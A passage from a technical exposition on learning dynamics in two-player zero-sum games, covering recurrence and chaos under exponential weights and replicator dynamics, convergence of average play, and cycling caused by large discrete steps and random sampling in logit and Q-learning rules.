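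As the flow carries a small ball of starting points forward, its images at regular intervals all have the same volume, so infinitely many of them cannot fit in a bounded region without overlapping. Running the flow backwards from an overlap shows that part of the original ball has returned to it. In 1890, while studying the motion of three bodies under gravity, Henri Poincaré proved the stronger result that all starting points in the ball, except a set of zero volume, return to it infinitely often.

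Recurrence does not depend on logit choice. Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove it for a wide class of strictly convex regularizers, even when the two players use different ones. They also prove it for rescaled zero-sum games and for networks of zero-sum games with an interior equilibrium. These results hold in continuous time, but when players take steps of finite size, play spirals outwards.

The flow preserves volume in every two-player game, zero-sum or not, because a player's payoffs for each action never depend on that player's own strategy. Boone and Piliouras (2019), in *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann*, observe that an interior rest point of such a flow cannot attract all the trajectories near it, since a ball of starting points around it would have to shrink. Exponential weights therefore cannot make a fully mixed equilibrium asymptotically stable in any two-player game.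 When payoffs are zero-sum, trajectories also stay bounded away from the edges.

### Why the averages still converge

Hofbauer, Sorin and Viossat (2009), in *Time Average Replicator and Best-Reply Dynamics*, give a short proof that a player using exponential weights does almost as well as the best single action in hindsight. Let Sᵢ be the row player's total for action i, starting from zero, and let W = Σᵢ exp(Sᵢ/τ). Measured in rounds, Sᵢ grows at the rate (Ay)ᵢ, so W grows at the rate W(x·Ay)/τ. Integrating from W = n at the start gives

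τ ln W(T) = τ ln n + ∫₀ᵀ x·Ay dt

The left side is at least as large as every Sᵢ(T), so no single action would have earned more than τ ln n above what the player earned, however long the game lasts and whatever the opponent does.

When both players learn in this way, the two guarantees combine. Let x̄ and ȳ be the players' average strategies over the first T rounds. Since Sᵢ(T)/T = (Aȳ)ᵢ, the best row earns at most τ ln n/T more against ȳ than the average payoff. The column player's best reply to x̄ is within τ ln m/T of the same average. Adding the two gives

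exploitability of (x̄, ȳ) ≤ τ(ln n + ln m)/T

This is the earlier bound for the logit equilibrium divided by T. With 100 actions per player and τ = 1, the exploitability of the average strategies is at most 0.0092 after 1,000 rounds, even if the current strategies are as exploitable as they were at the start. Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove the corresponding guarantee for their wider class of costs. They state it for any starting totals, but their proof needs equal ones. For logit choice with unequal starting totals, the logarithm of one over the smallest initial probability replaces ln n.

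*Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization* gives another proof of convergence in games with an interior equilibrium, and this proof also shows how fast the average strategy itself approaches equilibrium. Over a time t, ln(xᵢ/xₖ) changes by t times the difference between the payoffs of actions i and k against ȳ. This log-ratio stays bounded on a recurrent orbit, so the payoff difference shrinks like 1/t. In the matching pennies orbit between 28% and 72%, the column player's average probability of heads is within 0.47/t of one half, or about half a percentage point after 100 units of time.

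*On the robustness of learning in games with stochastically perturbed payoff observations* (Bravo and Mertikopoulos, 2014) adds random errors of any size to the payoffs that the players see. The averages still converge in zero-sum games with an interior equilibrium if the players gradually give their totals less weight.

### When the equilibrium leaves some actions out

If no minimax equilibrium uses every action, D falls instead of staying constant. Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that some equilibrium (x\*, y\*) uses every action that appears in any equilibrium, and that every other action does strictly worse against it than the value of the game. The derivative D' equals (x·Ay\* − v) + (v − x\*·Ay). Neither bracket can be positive, and at least one is negative as long as a player gives weight to an action that no equilibrium uses. The probabilities of those actions go to zero. If only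 one action per player survives, play converges. Otherwise it typically keeps cycling among the surviving actions.

Boone and Piliouras illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors plus a fourth action, Fork, which loses 10 to each of the other three. They study a single population playing against itself, which is equivalent to two players who start with identical strategies. The only equilibrium is to play rock, paper and scissors with probability one third each. Play converges to this equilibrium when it starts from one quarter on every action, but ends up cycling when it starts from (3/16, 5/16, 1/4, 1/4).

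The replicator dynamic explains the difference. The odds of Fork against the other three actions together fall exponentially at rate 10, from 1/3 to about 0.000015 after one unit of time. The other three all gain the same amount from beating Fork, so the ratios between them change as in ordinary rock-paper-scissors, only a little more slowly while Fork is still played. From the first start, the three are equally likely, which is already the equilibrium. From the second, they begin at 25%, 42% and 33% of their combined weight, and the conservation law keeps them on the cycle through that point, where each one's share moves between 24% and 43%.

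### Chaos in rock-paper-scissors

*Chaos in learning a simple two-person game* (Sato, Akiyama and Farmer, 2002) simulates the replicator dynamic for two players of rock-paper-scissors. A win pays 1 and a loss −1, and in a tie the column player pays the row player ε. For every ε, the game is zero-sum and its equilibrium is for both players to choose each action with probability one third.

The flow is Hamiltonian, meaning that it has the same structure as frictionless mechanics. The four log-ratios can be transformed into two pairs of coordinates that behave like positions and momenta, and D corresponds to the energy. If a Hamiltonian system with four variables has a second conserved quantity besides the energy, its motion is regular, and each trajectory winds around a doughnut-shaped surface, like the pair of clock hands whose speeds have an irrational ratio. Without a second conserved quantity,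 the motion can be chaotic, and a trajectory can wander through a three-dimensional region.

Sato and colleagues tested for chaos with Lyapunov exponents, which measure the average rate at which nearby trajectories separate. A positive exponent indicates chaos. A four-variable Hamiltonian flow has four exponents, two equal to zero and the other two equal in size with opposite signs, so the largest one is enough. They started the column player at (0.50, 0.25, 0.25) and the row player at (0.5, 0.01k, 0.5 − 0.01k), for k from 1 to 25, and reported exponents for the first five:

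| Start | D at the start | Largest exponent, ε = 0 | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.96 | 0.0010 | 0.0490 | 0.0616 |
| k = 2 | 0.74 | 0.0014 | 0.0353 | 0.0350 |
| k = 3 | 0.61 | 0.0004 | 0.0166 | 0.0281 |
| k = 4 | 0.52 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 0.0121 |
| k = 5 | 0.45 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 0.0002 |

The simulated orbits at ε = 0 were regular, so their true exponents are zero and the values in that column show the size of the numerical error. The smallest exponent that Sato and colleagues count as chaotic, 0.0121, is more than eight times the largest error. The first three starts are chaotic at ε = 0.25, and the first four at ε = 0.5. The chaotic starts in the table are those farthest from equilibrium, but Sato and colleagues describe the regular and chaotic orbits as finely interwoven, with a regular orbit arbitrarily close to every chaotic one, so a player cannot tell in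 advance whether a given start will produce a regular or chaotic orbit.

They argue that chaos helps to explain why players might never learn an equilibrium. If an opponent's strategy changed in a regular way, even a moderately clever player could extrapolate it and profit, which would give the opponent a reason to learn differently. Chaotic play leaves much less to exploit. But the exponents weaken this argument. With an exponent of 0.0616, a small difference takes about 11 units of time to double, roughly the length of one small cycle. A player who knew both strategies to within 1% could forecast play for about 75 units, or seven cycles, which is long enough to profit from the forecast.

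Sato and colleagues also note that each player's long-run average payoff on these orbits equals the equilibrium payoff, but payoffs fluctuate more, so a risk-averse player would prefer the equilibrium.

The orbits depend on the payoffs summing exactly to zero. When Sato and colleagues set the tie payoffs to −0.1 for one player and 0.05 for the other, play drifted to the boundary and cycled from rock to paper to scissors, staying longer near each pure strategy with each cycle. With 0.1 and −0.05, play also went to the boundary, but the time spent near each pure strategy varied irregularly.

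### How discounting removes the orbits

In the Q-learning flow, each log-ratio changes at its rate without discounting minus τzᵢ. Rock-paper-scissors has four log-ratios, so any volume of starting points shrinks like e^(−4τt). The equal mixture is both the logit equilibrium and the minimax equilibrium for every ε, so the quantity D, which is constant without discounting, satisfies D' ≤ −τD. Because D keeps falling away from the rest point, no other trajectory can return to where it started. The regular and chaotic orbits therefore disappear at any positive temperature, leaving only the rest point.

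The disappearance takes time if the temperature is low. The first start in the table has D = 0.96 and the last has D = 0.45, where the motion was regular even at ε = 0.5. At τ = 0.01, the bound allows D to take up to 75 units of time to fall from the first value to the second. Nearby trajectories can separate noticeably in that time, so a short simulation with weak discounting could look chaotic even though play eventually settles.

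### Two limits at zero temperature

Boltzmann Q-learning and smoothed fictitious play can be written as one system, yet they appear to behave differently as the temperature goes to zero. The logit dynamic tends to the best-response dynamic, in which average play moves straight towards a best response. This dynamic converges in every zero-sum game. If p and q are the players' current best responses to y and x, the exploitability of the averages is V = p·Ay − x·Aq, and

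V' = p·A(q − y) − (p − x)·Aq = −V

so V falls exactly like e^(−t). The Q-learning flow tends to the replicator dynamic, which cycles for ever if the equilibrium is interior and mixed.

The limits differ because the two flows measure time in different units. One unit is 1/α rounds in the logit dynamic and τ/α rounds in the Q-learning flow, so the eigenvalues are −1 ± iω/τ and −τ ± iω respectively. As τ falls, the logit dynamic spirals inward at a constant rate but rotates faster, while the Q-learning flow rotates at a constant rate but spirals inward more slowly. At any positive temperature, both flows follow the same trajectory.

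The limits also apply to different starting points. Suppose the row player in matching pennies shows heads 70% of the time at τ = 0.001. Logit choice produces this only if the column player's discounted average is 50.02% heads. A replicator cycle of moderate size therefore takes place while the averages are almost exactly at equilibrium. If the column player's average were 60% heads instead, the row player would be e^400 times as likely to play heads as tails. A replicator cycle of that size would last about 800 units, or 0.8/α rounds, and old payoffs would largely fade before it finished. The replicator dynamic then describes play poorly, and the best-response dynamic describes it well until the averages come within about τ of equilibrium.

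### Summed payoffs as a cooling logit response

As shown earlier, exponential weights is the logit response to average payoffs at temperature τ/t. Hofbauer and colleagues use this to connect exponential weights to the best-response dynamic. As t grows, each player's current strategy becomes a nearly exact best response to the opponent's average play, and each player's average moves towards their current strategy at rate 1/t. When time is rescaled to ln t, the averages follow the best-response dynamic with vanishing error, so they converge to the set of minimax equilibria even when no equilibrium is interior.

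The same view explains why the strategies keep cycling. Near equilibrium in matching pennies, a player's distance from an even split is roughly the distance of the opponent's average strategy from an even split, divided by the temperature. The average's distance and the temperature both fall like 1/t, so the player's own distance stays the same size.

Dziwoki and Horčík (2026), in *Perturbing Best Responses in Zero-Sum Games*, use this relation to bound how many rounds smoothed fictitious play needs to find an approximate equilibrium. In their version, each player adds Gumbel noise with a fixed scale, the temperature τ (β in the paper), to the total payoff of every action, then picks the action with the highest sum and records it. Because players add the noise to total rather than average payoffs, the rule is exponential weights with randomly drawn actions. For payoffs between 0 and 1 and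 at most n actions per player, the averages of the recorded actions reach an exploitability of at most ε in an expected number of rounds of order ln n/ε².

The proof fixes a number of rounds T in advance. With probability at least 3/4, the row player's total loss exceeds that of the best single action by no more than

τ ln n + T/(8τ) + √T

The first term is the one from the continuous-time argument. The second is the cost of taking steps of finite size, and the third comes from drawing actions at random. Setting τ = √(T/(8 ln n)) balances the first two. The column player has the same guarantee, so both hold at once with probability at least one half. Adding them and dividing by T bounds the exploitability by (2 + √(2 ln n))/√T, which equals ε when

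T = ((2 + √(2 ln n))/ε)²

If the averages are not good enough after T rounds, the players start again, and they need at most two attempts on average. With 100 actions and ε = 0.1, T is about 2,500 and the temperature on the totals is about 8.3. With 10,000 actions, T rises only to about 4,000, but reducing ε to 0.01 multiplies T by 100.

Without noise, the number of actions matters far more. Dziwoki and Horčík note that in some games ordinary fictitious play needs at least n rounds, and they cite a proof by Elad Hazan and Tomer Koren that any method using only exact best responses needs a number of rounds that grows roughly like √n. However, adding noise takes extra computation, because the player must draw a random number for every action in every round. The bound counts only rounds, so for very large games the saving in computing time depends on finding a more efficient way to add the noise.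 Dziwoki and Horčík do this for games in which each strategy is a sequence of moves, by perturbing only the rewards along the way. This noise does not exactly match the noise in the theorem, but it still reduced the number of rounds in their experiments. In randomly generated games, noise did not speed up convergence.

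## Cycling caused by large learning steps

The convergence proofs for the logit dynamic assume that players learn continuously, each always responding to the other's current strategy. Players who update in steps respond instead to the other's strategy at the last update. If the steps are large, play can cycle forever in a zero-sum game, even though the continuous dynamic converges in the same game at every positive temperature.

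### The four-round cycle in matching pennies

Let p and q be the row and column player's probabilities of heads, and write u = 2p − 1 and v = 2q − 1. Both numbers run from −1 (always tails) to 1 (always heads) and are 0 at an even split. Against v, heads earns the row player v on average and tails earns −v, so the logit response is u = tanh(βv). The function tanh is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1 with slope 1 at zero. The column player wants to mismatch, so iterated logit response becomes

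uₜ₊₁ = tanh(βvₜ), vₜ₊₁ = −tanh(βuₜ)

Apart from the sign, each round replaces a number of size s by one of size tanh(βs). If β is below 1, this is always less than βs, so play converges to an even split from every start. At β = 1 it still converges, but so slowly that after 100 rounds each player favours one side by about 56 to 44. Above 1, the size settles at the positive solution of

m = tanh(βm)

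Each player's sign flips every two rounds, so play repeats after four:

| Round | u | v | Row player's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | m | m | m² |
| 2 | m | −m | −m² |
| 3 | −m | −m | m² |
| 4 | −m | m | −m² |

The cycle grows quickly with precision. In any given round, each player chooses one side with probability 75% at β = 1.1 and about 98% at β = 2. Averaged over four rounds, both players show heads half the time and break even, as they would at equilibrium. But the exploitability of current play at β = 2 is 1.91 out of a possible 2, so an opponent who knew the pattern could win almost every round.

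The minus sign in the column player's equation produces the cycle. If both players wanted to match, the same m would give two new logit equilibria, one where both favour heads and one where both favour tails.

In *Stability of mixed-strategy-based iterative logit quantal response dynamics in game theory*, the logit equilibrium becomes unstable at the same precision β whether the players update simultaneously or take turns, each responding to the other's newest strategy. One of the paper's examples is a tennis game in which the two payoffs always sum to 10 and the only Nash equilibrium is mixed. With each player's payoffs divided by that player's largest payoff, the logit equilibrium becomes unstable at β of about 3.7. As β rises further, the logit equilibrium continues to approach the Nash equilibrium, but the iteration no longer converges to the logit equilibrium.

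### How small the steps must be

Suppose that each player moves only a fraction α of the way to the logit response:

uₜ₊₁ = uₜ + α[tanh(βvₜ) − uₜ], vₜ₊₁ = vₜ − α[tanh(βuₜ) + vₜ]

With α = 1 this is iterated logit response. With smaller α it is Boltzmann Q-learning with learning rate α, if the players see the expected payoffs of all their actions. In that case u and v describe the discounted averages of past play, and tanh(βv) and −tanh(βu) describe the players' current strategies.

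Near an even split, tanh(βv) is close to βv. Substituting this, squaring both equations and adding them gives

uₜ₊₁² + vₜ₊₁² = [(1 − α)² + α²β²](uₜ² + vₜ²)

The distance from the rest point shrinks when the bracket is below 1, which means

α < 2/(1 + β²)

The flow curves round the rest point while drifting inwards, but each step follows a straight line and so ends slightly outside the curve. This outward error is proportional to the square of the step size and the inward drift to the step size itself, so the drift exceeds the error when the steps are small enough.

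| β | Largest stable α | α that converges fastest, 1/(1 + β²) | Rounds until the gap is 1% of its size, at the fastest α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 13 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 87 |
| 10 | 0.0198 | 0.0099 | 926 |

Greater precision does not slow convergence under the flow, but in discrete steps the number of rounds needed to converge grows roughly as β², even with the best choice of α.

The earlier flow-based calculation for Q-learning at α = 0.01 gave about 460 rounds to close 99% of the gap at every temperature. That is accurate at τ = 1. At τ = 0.1 the discrete rule takes about 926 rounds, and at τ = 0.01 it never converges, because the largest stable α there is 0.0002.

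At τ = 0.01, players almost always play a best response, which makes it easy to estimate the loop that replaces convergence. While neither average crosses zero, |u| + |v| shrinks by a factor of 1 − α per round. Each time an average crosses zero, it overshoots, which adds about α to the sum. The two effects balance when |u| + |v| is about √α, or 0.1. The averages swing between roughly 45% and 55% heads, close enough to equilibrium that an observer could think they had converged. Each player, however, shows the same side almost every time for about twenty rounds, then switches.

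### From a spiral to a closed loop

When α or β passes the stability threshold, the rest point still exists but repels nearby play. Trajectories can't spiral out indefinitely, because tanh flattens, so a player responds hardly more strongly to a large imbalance than to a moderate one. The outward error is larger than the inward pull near the rest point but smaller far from it, so play settles on a closed loop in between. A change in the kind of long-run behaviour a system has as a parameter passes a threshold is called a bifurcation. This one is a Neimark–Sacker bifurcation, the discrete-time counterpart of the Hopf bifurcation in flows.

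The loop's radius grows like the square root of the distance past the threshold, so cycling is visible even slightly above it. At α = 0.2, the threshold is β = 3. At β = 3.2, the averages swing between about 42% and 58% heads, and current play swings between about 26% and 74%. One trip around the loop takes about ten rounds, but it need not take a whole number of rounds, so play can circle the loop without ever repeating exactly.

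The logit dynamic can also have limit cycles that are not caused by the step size. *Multiple equilibria and limit cycles in evolutionary games with Logit Dynamics* (2012) gives examples with three strategies, where the cycles arise through a Hopf bifurcation. The Lyapunov function rules out such cycles in zero-sum games. So if a simulated logit dynamic keeps cycling in a zero-sum game, the step size is the cause, and a sufficiently small step will remove the cycle.

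Discrete steps can also produce chaos, even with two actions per player. In *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games*, Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2017) studied a family of learning rules that includes fictitious play and the best-response process as limiting cases. In games whose best responses form a cycle, such as matching pennies, they found limit cycles or low-dimensional chaos when players adapt quickly. Fictitious play converges in these games and best-response play does not. They also derived the thresholds between these two cases at which learning becomes unstable.

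### Rock-paper-scissors and larger games

The same calculation works in any zero-sum game where every action is in use. The linearised flow has eigenvalues −1 ± iβω, as shown earlier, and a step of size α is stable if

α < 2/(1 + β²ω²)

for the largest ω. In matching pennies ω = 1. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and 0 for a tie, ω = 1/√3, so iterated logit response is stable near the equal mixture up to β = √3, or about 1.73.

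Umezuki (2018), in *Bifurcation analysis of the rock–paper–scissors game with discrete-time logit dynamics*, found that an attracting loop appears around the Nash equilibrium through a Neimark–Sacker bifurcation. For some parameters there is also an attracting cycle of period three, which can coexist with the loop or with an attracting equilibrium. Local stability of the equilibrium therefore doesn't guarantee that play converges to it from every starting point.

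Very precise players would cycle with period three, since paper beats rock, scissors beat paper and rock beats scissors. Under iterated logit response with ties worth 0, a numerical solution shows that such a cycle exists once β exceeds about 3.1. When it first appears, each player puts 87% probability on one action, 12% on another and less than 1% on the third. For β between 1.73 and about 3.1, the equal mixture is unstable but this cycle does not yet exist.

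Wang's condition for a unique logit equilibrium is that β times the strength of the feedback between strategies is below 2. This condition also guarantees that iterated logit response converges from every starting point. Logit choice changes probabilities by at most β/2 times the change in payoffs, so under Wang's condition each round brings any two strategy pairs closer together. The older version of this argument used β instead of β/2 and therefore required the product to be below 1. Wang's condition also allows several players with different precisions.

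| Game | Wang's condition guarantees convergence for | The rest point is stable for |
|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | β below 1 | β below 1 |
| The worked game with payoffs 2, −1, −1, 1 | β below 0.8 | β below about 0.82 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | β below 1.15 | β below 1.73 |

The condition is exact in matching pennies and nearly exact in the worked game. In rock-paper-scissors, there are cases where the equal mixture attracts nearby play but the condition does not rule out a cycle farther away. The condition also does not use the zero-sum structure, so it is the same for matching pennies and the corresponding coordination game.

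At zero temperature, play cycles however small the step. Bednarik and Hofbauer (2017), in *Discretized best-response dynamics for the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, studied a population in which a fraction h/(1 + h) of the players switch to the best response at each step. In continuous time, the population converges to the equal mixture. For any positive h, the mixture is repelling, and play ends up in a ring around it. The ring's inner edge lies at a distance from the mixture proportional to h, and its outer edge at a distance proportional to √h. At h = 0.01, one action's share can reach about 38.6% while another's is exactly one third. At h = 0.0001, it can reach 33.9%, so a step a hundred times smaller makes the ring only about ten times narrower.

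Smaller steps also make the motion inside the ring more complicated. A cycle of period three exists at every step size. As h falls, cycles of period 6, 9 and so on also appear, and the starting point determines which cycle play reaches. *Periodic attractor in the discrete time best-response dynamics* (2019) proves that play ends up on a finite, periodic set, so this process is not chaotic.

### Instability as a limit on precision

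Players should choose more precisely as experience improves their payoff estimates. Compte (2025), in *Endogenous Barriers to Learning*, argues that this process can stop itself, because a player learns accurate payoffs only while the opponent's behaviour is steady. If precision rises far enough that play starts to cycle, the estimates get worse again. Compte therefore starts from β = 0, raises β in small increments and stops when iterated logit response no longer converges. The final β is the limit precision, and the logit equilibrium at that β is the predicted behaviour.

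In the worked game, whose minimax equilibrium is (0.4, 0.4), the process stops at β of about 0.82, near the strategies (0.5, 0.4). The row player would keep choosing at random indefinitely, even though the column player could gain 0.2 on average by always choosing column 2, and the column player would not take that gain. In matching pennies, the limit precision is 1, but the prediction is still the Nash equilibrium because an even split is the logit equilibrium at every β.

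Compte proves that high precision destabilises any isolated mixed equilibrium. When a player's strategy shifts slightly, the opponent's payoffs change in proportion, and logit choice multiplies the change by β. If β is large enough, the opponent's response is larger than the original shift. Games without a pure equilibrium therefore have a finite limit precision, except in special cases. Convergence can also fail in games with a pure equilibrium. In one of Compte's centipede games, in which two players decide when to take a growing pot, the process converges up to β = 0.3, cycles from 0.31 to 29.9 and converges again above that. Players whose precision rose gradually would get stuck at 0.3, although a stable equilibrium exists at high precision.

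This approach has the advantage of not requiring a precision fitted to data. If the experimenter doubles everyone's payoffs, the limit precision halves and the predicted behaviour stays the same.

However, the prediction depends heavily on how fast behaviour adjusts. With partial adjustment, the limit precision in matching pennies is √(2/α − 1), which is 1 at α = 1, 3 at α = 0.2 and about 14 at α = 0.01. In zero-sum games, the limit grows without bound as α goes to zero, and it disappears under smoothed fictitious play, where the steps shrink like 1/t and every fixed precision is eventually stable. Compte acknowledges that more gradual adjustment would raise the limit.

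*Memory and limit cycles in rock-scissors-paper* (Burridge, 2015) shows a similar limit emerging from competition between players. Each agent in a group remembers the moves in its last m encounters, finds the best response to that sample and shifts its strategy towards it by a fraction ε. In a group of 100 agents with a memory of 100, oscillations died out at ε = 0.0005 and persisted at ε = 0.001. The product εm² determines whether they persist. A longer memory pushes play away from equilibrium in two ways: it makes the sample more accurate, so choices respond more sharply, by a factor of about √m, and it makes the information older.

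Burridge then let successful agents multiply, starting with 199 agents with a memory of 10 and one with a memory of 100. The long memory spread at first, because agents who had it judged the best response more accurately. Once there were enough of them to cause cycles, their older data were out of date and they lost the advantage. The population then stayed close to the point where cycling begins. This result requires unequal payoffs for rock, scissors and paper, because when the payoffs are equal, an even split is optimal and the noise in a short memory does no harm.

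### Exponential weights at a fixed step size

Exponential weights has no inward pull, so even a tiny step sends it outwards. In continuous time its distance D from an interior minimax equilibrium (x\*, y\*) stays constant. In discrete time, the row player's new probabilities are

xᵢ exp(β(Ay)ᵢ)/Z, where Z = Σₖ xₖ exp(β(Ay)ₖ)

The row player's part of D therefore changes by ln Z − βx\*·Ay. Since the exponential function is convex, ln Z is at least βx·Ay, and the column player's part satisfies the matching inequality. When the two are added, the terms x·Ay cancel:

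Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ ≥ β(x·Ay\* − x\*·Ay) = 0

The right side is zero because every action earns the value of the game against an interior equilibrium strategy. D therefore never falls, and it rises whenever either player has actions with different payoffs. *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2018) introduced this way of bounding the change in D from below, whereas earlier work had bounded it from above. *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games* (Cheung, 2018) proves that play approaches the boundary at every constant step size, including in networks of such games. Some researchers had expected the discrete rule to inherit the recurrence of the replicator dynamic.

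In matching pennies with learning step β, the squared distance from an even split grows by a factor of 1 + β² per round while play is near the centre. The distance doubles about every 139 rounds at β = 0.1 and about every 13,900 at β = 0.01, so a smaller step slows the movement away from the even split but does not prevent it.

Average play still converges, though more slowly than under the flow. In matching pennies with small β, balancing the overshoots as before gives the averages an exploitability of about √(2/t) after t rounds, whereas the flow's bound shrinks like 1/t. After 10,000 rounds at β = 0.1, the averages have an exploitability of about 0.014, while each player shows the same side for about 280 rounds in a row. Bailey and Piliouras (2019), in *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, prove a related result for two-by-two zero-sum games. If players use online gradient descent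 with a fixed step size, a player's average shortfall against the best single action in hindsight goes to zero. Their proof relies on play moving away from equilibrium. Drawing actions at random does not make play converge either. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) shows that play then concentrates near pure strategies.

Discounting the totals adds a pull toward the centre. If each player keeps a fraction 1 − α of the old totals each round, the growth factor near the centre becomes (1 − α)² + β², which is below 1 when β² < α(2 − α). At β = 0.1, this requires forgetting slightly more than 0.5% of the totals per round.

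### Random games with fifty actions

Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, used this discounted rule to study how common cycling is in large games. They gave each player 50 actions and drew the payoffs from a normal distribution, with a correlation Γ between the two players' payoffs in each cell. At Γ = −1 the game is zero-sum, and at Γ = 0 the payoffs are unrelated. Players respond to each other's mixed strategies, so the only randomness is in the draw of the payoffs.

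At β = 0.01, play usually converged when Γ was near −1 and α was large (a short memory). When Γ was near 0 and α was small, play usually ended in limit cycles or chaos. The most complicated chaos occurred near Γ = −0.6 with long memories, and Galla and Farmer could not explain why. In their most complicated example, an action could have a probability as low as 10⁻⁷² for long periods and then suddenly become likely.

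Galla and Farmer argue that the dimension of the chaos affects whether anyone could learn the game. An observant player can forecast an opponent who follows a cycle or a low-dimensional pattern, and do better by using a different learning rule. Forecasting high-dimensional chaos would take an impractical amount of data, so they conjectured that no learning rule settles down in some games. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (2016) replicates the two-player results and finds that complex dynamics become more likely as the number of players grows.

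In the zero-sum case, Γ = −1, these results appear to conflict with the convergence theorem. The temperature at rest in Galla and Farmer's rule is α/β, so at Γ = −1 the flow converges for every positive α, however long the memory. The step size matters little at β = 0.01. Their payoffs are scaled so that the matrix A stretches a vector by a factor of at most about 2. At that scale the rest point is stable if β² < α(2 − α), which holds for every α above about 0.00005.

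The theorem applies only when Γ is exactly −1. For other values, the result of Hussain and colleagues on Q-learning guarantees convergence when the temperature exceeds half of ‖A + Bᵀ‖. In large random games this works out at

α/β > √(2(1 + Γ))

The right side is 0 at Γ = −1, but rises to 0.14 at Γ = −0.99 and 0.45 at Γ = −0.9. At β = 0.01, the thresholds for α are 0.0014 and 0.0045. Play may also converge below them, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The condition still shows how a long memory could destabilise a game that is very nearly zero-sum.

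Slow convergence can also look like instability. In an exactly zero-sum game, D is guaranteed to shrink at a rate of at least α per round, so at α = 0.0001 it could take up to 10,000 rounds to fall by a factor of 2.7. Galla and Farmer saw runs that followed a complicated path for a long time and then suddenly collapsed to a fixed point.

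## Random play and learning only from one's own payoffs

The convergence proofs for the logit dynamic describe average play that moves smoothly in its expected direction. Play does not move this way when players draw their actions at random. In matching pennies, a column player who mixes evenly has about a one in six chance of showing heads at least seven times in ten rounds, and a row player who learns from such a run will start to favour heads even though the column player still mixes evenly. Whether these chance runs matter in the long run depends on how much weight each new round gets.

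### Step sizes that shrink

In smoothed fictitious play, z is the column player's frequency of each action so far and w is the row player's. The change in z after a round splits into an expected part and a surprise:

zₜ₊₁ = zₜ + [L(−Aᵀwₜ) − zₜ]/(t + 1) + ξₜ₊₁/(t + 1)

The surprise ξ is the action drawn, written as a list with a 1 for that action and 0 for the others, minus the list of probabilities of drawing each action. Its average is zero whatever has happened before. Stochastic approximation, a branch of probability theory, compares processes of this kind with the flow they follow on average.

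The comparison works because the steps 1/t have an infinite sum, which lets the expected motion carry play any distance, and a finite sum of squares, which makes the combined effect of later surprises shrink to zero. In matching pennies each surprise has a variance of at most 1/4, and the surprises after round t, weighted by their steps, have a total variance of at most 1/(4t). The shift they cause in the averages therefore has a standard deviation of at most 5 percentage points after 100 rounds and 0.5 points after 10,000.

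Play therefore follows the flow more and more closely over any fixed stretch of the slowed clock, on which round t takes 1/t units of time. Small errors could still add up over an infinite run, which is why Hofbauer and Sandholm need chain recurrence. A theorem by Michel Benaïm implies that, with probability one, the averages converge to a set of chain recurrent states of the flow. In a zero-sum game, the logit equilibrium is the only such state. Outside any small neighbourhood of it, the Lyapunov function V falls by at least some fixed amount in each unit of time. Sufficiently small jumps cannot make up that loss, so a path with such jumps cannot leave any other state and return to it.

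Smoothed fictitious play therefore converges to the logit equilibrium with probability one in every two-player zero-sum game, from any starting point. The choice probabilities also converge, because they are continuous functions of the averages. Earlier proofs covered only games with two strategies per player.

Convergence can still be slow. If the column player's frequency of heads is 1/2 + b, heads earns the row player 4b more than tails, and for small b the logit response is to play heads with probability of about 1/2 + βb. Near the even split, the players' responses to each other rotate the pair of averages around the centre without changing its expected distance from it. Each average then has a variance of about 1/(4t), the same as the average of t tosses of a fair coin. After 1,000 rounds it is typically 1.6 percentage points from one half. At τ = 0.1 the precision β is 10, so the players'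 choice probabilities are still about 16 points from one half.

### A constant step size

With a constant step α, as in Boltzmann Q-learning, every surprise has the same weight, and play never settles. Williams (2018), in *Stochastic Stability in Discounted Stochastic Fictitious Play*, compares this with shrinking steps, under which beliefs typically converge with probability one within a single run. With a constant step, beliefs follow the same flow but converge only in distribution. Runs with a smaller α stay closer to the flow, but each run keeps fluctuating randomly. In a game with several stable equilibria, random shocks occasionally move beliefs from one to another. A zero-sum game has only one logit equilibrium, so play can only fluctuate around it.

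Matching pennies shows how large the fluctuations are. Let a and b be the row and column players' discounted frequencies of heads, each minus one half. Near the even split,

aₜ₊₁ = (1 − α)aₜ + αβbₜ + αξ₁, bₜ₊₁ = (1 − α)bₜ − αβaₜ + αξ₂

where ξ₁ and ξ₂ are independent surprises with a variance of about 1/4. Square both equations, add them and take the average. The products of a and b cancel, and the products with the surprises average to zero, which leaves

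E[aₜ₊₁² + bₜ₊₁²] = [(1 − α)² + α²β²] E[aₜ² + bₜ²] + α²/2

In the long run the two expectations are equal, and by symmetry a and b have the same variance:

variance of each average ≈ (α/4)/(2 − α(1 + β²))

The denominator is positive exactly when the noise-free rule is stable. The played probabilities deviate from one half by β times as much as the averages do.

| α | β | Typical deviation of the averages, in percentage points | Typical deviation of the played probabilities |
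|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 0.01 | 3 | 3.6 | 11 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 0.0001 | 10 | 0.35 | 3.5 |

The formula overstates the noise when αβ² is not small, because a player who shows heads with probability 1/2 + d produces surprises with variance 1/4 − d², slightly below 1/4. Correcting for this cancels the β² term and leaves α/(4(2 − α)), or about α/8, at any precision for which the straight-line approximation to logit choice holds. Precision therefore has little effect on how far the averages wander, but a large effect on how strongly the players respond to them.

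At α = 0.01 and β = 10, for example, the noise-free rule converges. The formula would put the played probabilities 50 points from an even split, the maximum possible, so the approximation has failed. The averages wander by only three or four points, but a player who believes that the opponent shows heads 53.5% of the time plays one side about 80% of the time. An observer would see both players lean strongly one way and then the other, with no sign of convergence.

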